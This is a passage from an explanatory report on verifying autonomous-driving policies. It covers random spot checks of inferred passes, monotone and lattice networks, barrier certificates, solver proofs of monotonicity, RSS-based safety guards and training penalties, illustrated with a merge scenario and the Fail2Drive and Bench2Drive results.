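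NLC's developers dealt with this by updating the value only when a test would raise it, so the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network on which language models are built. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The criteria were better measures of variety, correctly reflecting how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 set-ups and how evenly the inputs represented different categories in 30.

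Neuron coverage can therefore help a tester notice that a new test resembles earlier ones. It gives no reason to count an untested input as passed, and neither does the tool and workflow coverage that testers use for language-model agents.

### Spot-checking the order

A tester can also check the difficulty order while using it, by spending part of the budget on randomly chosen easier tests. In the example with 160,000 tests, the 400 calculated tests would cover all the easier ones if the system were rational. Suppose the system passes all 400, and the tester then runs 300 tests drawn at random from the easier ones it is inferred to pass.

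If all 300 pass, at most about 1% of the inferred passes are wrong, with 95% confidence. The total is 700 tests instead of 160,000. But if the order covers 80,000 tests, up to about 800 of them could still fail.

| Random easier tests, all passed | Share of inferred passes that could be wrong |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty checks are too few to rule out violations like those in the eight autopilots. With a failure rate of 1.7%, the lowest among the systems that failed easier tests, 60 checks would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, and 300 checks would have a more than 99% chance.

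The checks should be randomly chosen, not evenly spaced, because an even grid can miss a narrow band of failures like Transfuser's. The tester should also fix the number of checks in advance, because stopping after a run of passes would make the result look better than it is.

If behaviour varies between runs, one run at each of 300 random points is better than 300 runs at a single point. If all 300 runs pass, the upper bound on the average failure rate over all the inferred passes is 1%, although a few points could still fail much more often. One failure raises that bound to about 1.6%, and the tester then has to repeat both the easier and the harder test to rule out chance. If the failure is repeatable, the order of difficulty doesn't hold for this system, and the tester should run more tests around that point before relying on any inference there.

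The same approach works for determinacy. The tester restarts the system from 300 random states along its passed runs. If none of these restarts leads to a failure, at most 1% of the states along those runs would lead to one after a restart.

The 1% limit does not depend on the order, because 300 random tests would give the same limit even if nobody had run the 400 hard ones. The hard tests are still useful because they target faults that a random sample would probably miss, such as a car that goes too early only when the other car is within a particular 4 m range. Together, the two sets show that the system passes the hardest cases and that failures among the easier ones are uncommon.

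That is still far from the reliability Li and colleagues call for. If a car made one such merge an hour, the tester would need 300 million spot checks to show fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the same number as without the order.

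## Designing or constraining a policy so that the inference holds

Spot checks can limit how many of the inferred passes are wrong, but they don't make the inference more reliable. In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues recommend that developers make it more reliable by designing autopilots to be testable, by which they mean rational and determinate. They think traditional design methods can achieve this, at least in theory, but doubt that anyone could guarantee that an end-to-end system is rational.

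Determinacy is the easier property to design for. For example, a car's braking rate should depend only on its current speed and its distance from the obstacle. This makes the ride less comfortable, because the car can't ease into its braking.

Rationality is harder because it concerns how the policy's response changes between situations. Designers can build a suitable regularity into the network, train for it, prove it after training, or impose it from outside with explicit rules.

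### Networks whose output can only rise

A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers its output. At a merge, the output could be a score for going first, and the car goes first if the score reaches a threshold. If the score never falls as the arriving car's starting distance increases, and the car goes first when that distance is 142 m, it also goes first at 160 m.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe the simplest way to build such a network. No weight may be negative, and the activation (the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum) must never fall as its input rises. Every layer then preserves the order of its inputs, and so does the whole network. For the merge in which Apollo needs 142 m to the arriving car and 8 m to the stationary one, two neurons are enough:

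score = min(0, xₐ − 142) + min(0, f − 8),

where xₐ and f are the two distances, and the car goes if the score is 0. At 160 m and 10 m the score is 0, so the car goes. At 120 m and 10 m it is −22, and at 160 m and 5 m it is −3, so the car waits.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z). Sartor and colleagues explain that with non-negative weights, a ReLU network can represent only convex functions, whose value midway between two points is never above the average of the values at those points. Such a network can't learn the merge rule, which requires waiting when the distances are 0 and 100 m, and also when they are 300 and 0 m. If the network's score is below the threshold in both cases, it is also below the threshold midway between them, at 150 and 50 m, so the network waits even though both cars are far enough away. The example above avoids this by using ReLU's mirror image, min(0,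 z). Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers can approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between the two types.

Lattice networks instead store output values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. Training keeps the value at each corner at least as high as the value at any neighbouring corner with a lower input. If the two inputs are the distances to two cars, scaled from 0 (near) to 1 (far), corner values of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give a high score only when both cars are far away.

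A policy can be monotone in some inputs and unconstrained in others. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023), as summarised in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), describes how to build such a network. The designer specifies whether the output should rise with each input, fall with it, or be unconstrained, and keeps all later layers monotone. For example, the output would rise with the arriving car's distance, fall with its speed, and be unconstrained in the time of day.

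A monotone network's accuracy depends heavily on its design. On a data set for predicting heart disease, Sartor and colleagues' network was right 94% of the time, a lattice network 86%, and an older design built from minimums and maximums 75%. All three are monotone, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy a network loses by being monotone.

### What a monotone decision guarantees

Suppose that "go" always means full acceleration, and that the network chooses an action at every time step from the current distances and speeds. In the harder test, the ego vehicle goes at every step and passes. In the easier test, the arriving car starts farther away, so the network also chooses "go" at the first step. The ego vehicle then moves exactly as before, and the arriving car is still farther away than it was at the same step of the harder test. The same argument applies at each later step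 until the merge is complete. The ego vehicle therefore repeats the manoeuvre that passed the harder test, and the criticality order guarantees that this manoeuvre is safe in the easier one.

This argument fails if the manoeuvre can change. The policy that eased off at 160 m chose to go at both distances, so its decision was monotone, but it still failed the easier test. Making its merge time monotone wouldn't have helped, because the time already rose steadily with distance, from 3.7 to 5.0 seconds. The quantity that must not fall is the spare time,

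s(x) = (x − B(L))/L − T(x),

where T(x) is the time the policy takes to reach the merge point, L the speed limit and B(L) the arriving car's braking distance. For that policy, s fell from about zero at 142 m to −0.5 seconds at 160 m. A designer could have a monotone network output s and calculate the merge time from it. A car with no shortfall at 142 m would then have none at any greater distance, as long as it reached the merge point when planned.

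A monotone rule can still have its threshold in the wrong place. A car that goes whenever the arriving car is at least 130 m away follows a monotone rule but fails when the distance is between 130 and 142 m. Monotonicity also doesn't prevent faults elsewhere in the software. In Apollo's lane changes, a monotone rule would have prevented the needless waiting at middle distances but not the software failures.

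A camera image has no input for distance. When the arriving car moves from 142 to 160 m, some pixels get brighter and others darker, so designers can only make the later layers monotone in something the earlier layers estimate. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) did this with a network that tells pairs of handwritten digits apart. The output had to rise with one internal neuron and fall with another, and the constraint barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. When the paper combined chest X-rays with patient records, it made the output monotone in the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations, but left the image unconstrained.

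For a driver, the guarantee would then apply to the estimated distance. If the earlier layers estimate 142 m correctly but estimate 160 m as 130 m, the car can go in the harder test at 142 m and wait in the easier one at 160 m.

The strongest recent results also require the surroundings to be monotone. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train a monotone network as a barrier certificate, a function that is low for starting states, high for unsafe ones, and cannot go from low to high during any run of the system. Because both the network and the system preserve order, checking the corners of a limited number of boxes covers every state inside them.

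A November 2026 paper reported a proof that traffic density stays below a set limit in a motorway model with 1,000 variables. The proof used 151,001 simulator samples and took about nine minutes. One earlier method reached no result within 12 hours, and another ran out of memory.

In that model, more traffic is always worse. A merge doesn't work this way when the ego vehicle goes second, because moving the arriving car farther away can turn a safe response into a crash. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. However, their test problems include motorway traffic as a whole, and none models an individual driver.

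### Proving that a trained network respects the order

Instead of restricting the weights, engineers can train an ordinary network and then check whether it is monotone. Liu and colleagues do this for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons between input and output. Each neuron is either on or off. If neuron i has input weight wᵢ for the distance and output weight aᵢ, the slope of the network's output with respect to the distance is

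Σ aᵢ wᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A solver searches the whole input region for the lowest possible slope. If that is zero or more, the output never falls as the distance rises.

A hundred neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but the solver can rule out most of them in groups. Liu and colleagues ran their checks for 100 neurons in under four seconds on a 48-core computer, but they considered exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables. A solver that stops early can still give a lower limit for the slope, and if that limit isn't negative, the slope can't be either.

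A deeper network can be proved monotone by splitting it into two-layer blocks and proving each one monotone. This test is stricter than necessary, since a network can be monotone even if some of its blocks aren't, so every block has to be trained to pass.

They also show why testing one input at a time isn't enough. In a network that predicted reoffending, the predicted risk behaved correctly when they varied each of four features of a person's criminal record separately, but they found a violation when they changed several together. Someone testing merges should likewise move the arriving and stationary cars farther away both one at a time and together.

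*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, October 2026) states that exact methods for checking neural networks scale poorly with the number of neurons. Most practical tools therefore calculate bounds that contain every possible output but may be too wide.

Their own network is the difference of two monotone networks, Φ₊ − Φ₋. It can represent functions that rise and fall, so it doesn't guarantee a monotone decision, but its output is easy to bound. For inputs between a lower corner l and an upper corner u, the output is never more than

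Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l).

Suppose such a network plans the merge time, and this limit is at most 3.7 seconds for all distances from 142 to 160 m. Then every planned merge in that range leaves the arriving car enough room. The decision doesn't need to be monotone, because the calculation covers the easier tests directly.

For an eight-layer network with a single input, calculating the limits took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for the established method CROWN and 4.3 seconds for its more precise version, α-CROWN. The resulting range was about 5% wider than α-CROWN's.

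The constrained networks were slightly less accurate than unconstrained ones, with R², the share of variation a model explains, at most 0.011 lower on average. Fingerhut and colleagues also penalised wide ranges during training. In a simulated system of tanks, a light penalty lowered R² only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, but a penalty 100 times as heavy lowered it to 0.86. These experiments used small prediction tasks. The limits apply to the network's output, so a tester would still have to show that the car carries out the plan.

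### Rules around the network

A third approach leaves the network unchanged and checks its commands. A shield replaces unsafe commands before they reach the car. A fallback controller takes full control and carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. It has to take over early enough to complete that manoeuvre, so stopping before a stationary obstacle requires the car's braking distance plus the distance it travels during the handover.

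Many shields for driving use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use an RSS-style safe distance to a vehicle ahead:

d = v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀) + vδ.

Here v and a are the ego vehicle's speed and braking rate, v₀ and a₀ are the other vehicle's, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. If both vehicles brake at 5 m/s² and the delay is half a second, an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s needs a gap of 20 m behind a vehicle moving at 10 m/s and 30 m behind a stationary one.

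Their guard turns this distance into a limit on throttle and braking. Other rules cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. If the network's command breaks a limit, the guard sends the nearest permitted command instead.

Unlike the network, the guard's explicit rule guarantees that, with everything else unchanged, a greater distance to the obstacle never tightens the limit. The guard therefore permits at 40 m any command it permits at 20 m. If its limit is safe at the shorter distance, it is safe at the longer one, whatever the network proposes.

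In practice, this guard isn't fully independent of the network. It checks for obstacles in a corridor around the network's planned path, and narrows that corridor when the path swings around an obstacle. So if the network plans a different path in the easier test, an obstacle can fall outside the corridor and go unchecked.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues put the guard around TransFuser v6, which they did not retrain. They tested it on Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but in one of them the objects are unfamiliar or arranged differently. They also tested it on Bench2Drive, whose situations were very familiar to the model.

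| Routes | Success without guard | Success with guard | Driving score without guard | Driving score with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

Fail2Drive's pairs of familiar and unfamiliar routes come close to a test of consistency. If the same responses are safe on both routes in a pair, the two rank equally in the criticality order, and a rational driver that passes one should pass the other. The success rate was 22.6 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar routes without the guard, and 11.0 points lower with it. The figures without the guard come from the public leaderboard rather than the researchers' own runs, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap between the two results.

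The guard's main effect was fewer crashes but more delay. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car because it couldn't plan a new path.

Stopping or slowing down is the wrong remedy for some merges. The policy that failed at 160 m merged too slowly, so limiting its throttle would have made the problem worse. A shield for merging needs a clearance check, like the one in Bozga and Sifakis' controller, and a fixed controller for the merge itself. When the network outputs "go", the car merges only if the arriving car is at least 142 m away, and it then always accelerates fully. If the distances are correct, the car either waits or makes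 a merge known to be safe, and the network affects only how long it waits.

Adding a safety module isn't enough. InterFuser has one that adjusts the car's speed, and it still failed easier merges and lane changes. In most of the failed lane changes, the arriving car ran into InterFuser, which slowing down doesn't prevent. In one series of merges, however, InterFuser hit the arriving car when waiting would have been safe. Either the module had wrong information about that car, or its rules didn't cover the situation. A tester could find out which by giving the module exact positions from the simulator and repeating the series.

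The rules can work with imperfect perception. Overestimating the distance to the arriving car is dangerous, but underestimating it only causes delay. If perception never overestimates by more than 15 m, the car can require an estimated distance of 157 m instead of 142 m. The tester then has to show that the 15 m limit holds, including for unusual vehicles and in bad weather. This is a more specific task than showing that the whole autopilot drives safely, but it is still difficult when perception relies on a trained network.

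A rule layer can also catch some mistakes by language-model agents. For the agent that booked a room for four people instead of eight, conventional code could compare the number of seats with the number of people before confirming the booking. The check would work whether or not the instruction also requested a screen. It would still depend on reading "eight people" correctly from the instruction, much as the car's rules depend on perception.

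### Training on the order itself

Designers can also add the comparison between situations that ordinary imitation training lacks. If m is the policy's safety margin, such as its spare time at a merge, the training objective becomes

average imitation error + λ Σ max(0, m(H) − m(E))²,

where each H is a harder test, E is an easier one, and λ sets how much the order counts. The policy with a margin of zero at 142 m and −0.5 seconds at 160 m would receive a penalty of 0.25λ for that pair. This also works for networks that use cameras, because a simulator can render both situations and the designer never has to say which pixels should rise.

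A penalty alone guarantees nothing outside the situations it samples. Sartor and colleagues note that such penalties usually apply to the training data, so the order may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues instead draw 1,024 random points from the whole input range at each training step and penalise negative slopes there. If the solver can't prove that the trained network is monotone, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. The penalty makes a proof more likely, but only the solver's proof guarantees monotonicity, so the method is limited to networks the solver can handle.

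The penalty for pairs can also be zero for a policy that fails both tests, such as one with a margin of −0.5 seconds in each. The designer therefore has to check the results on the harder tests as well as the number of violations.

Designers can also train on violations found in testing, which has had mixed results in games. With either method, the pairs used in training can't serve as evidence afterwards, so the tester still needs new random checks.
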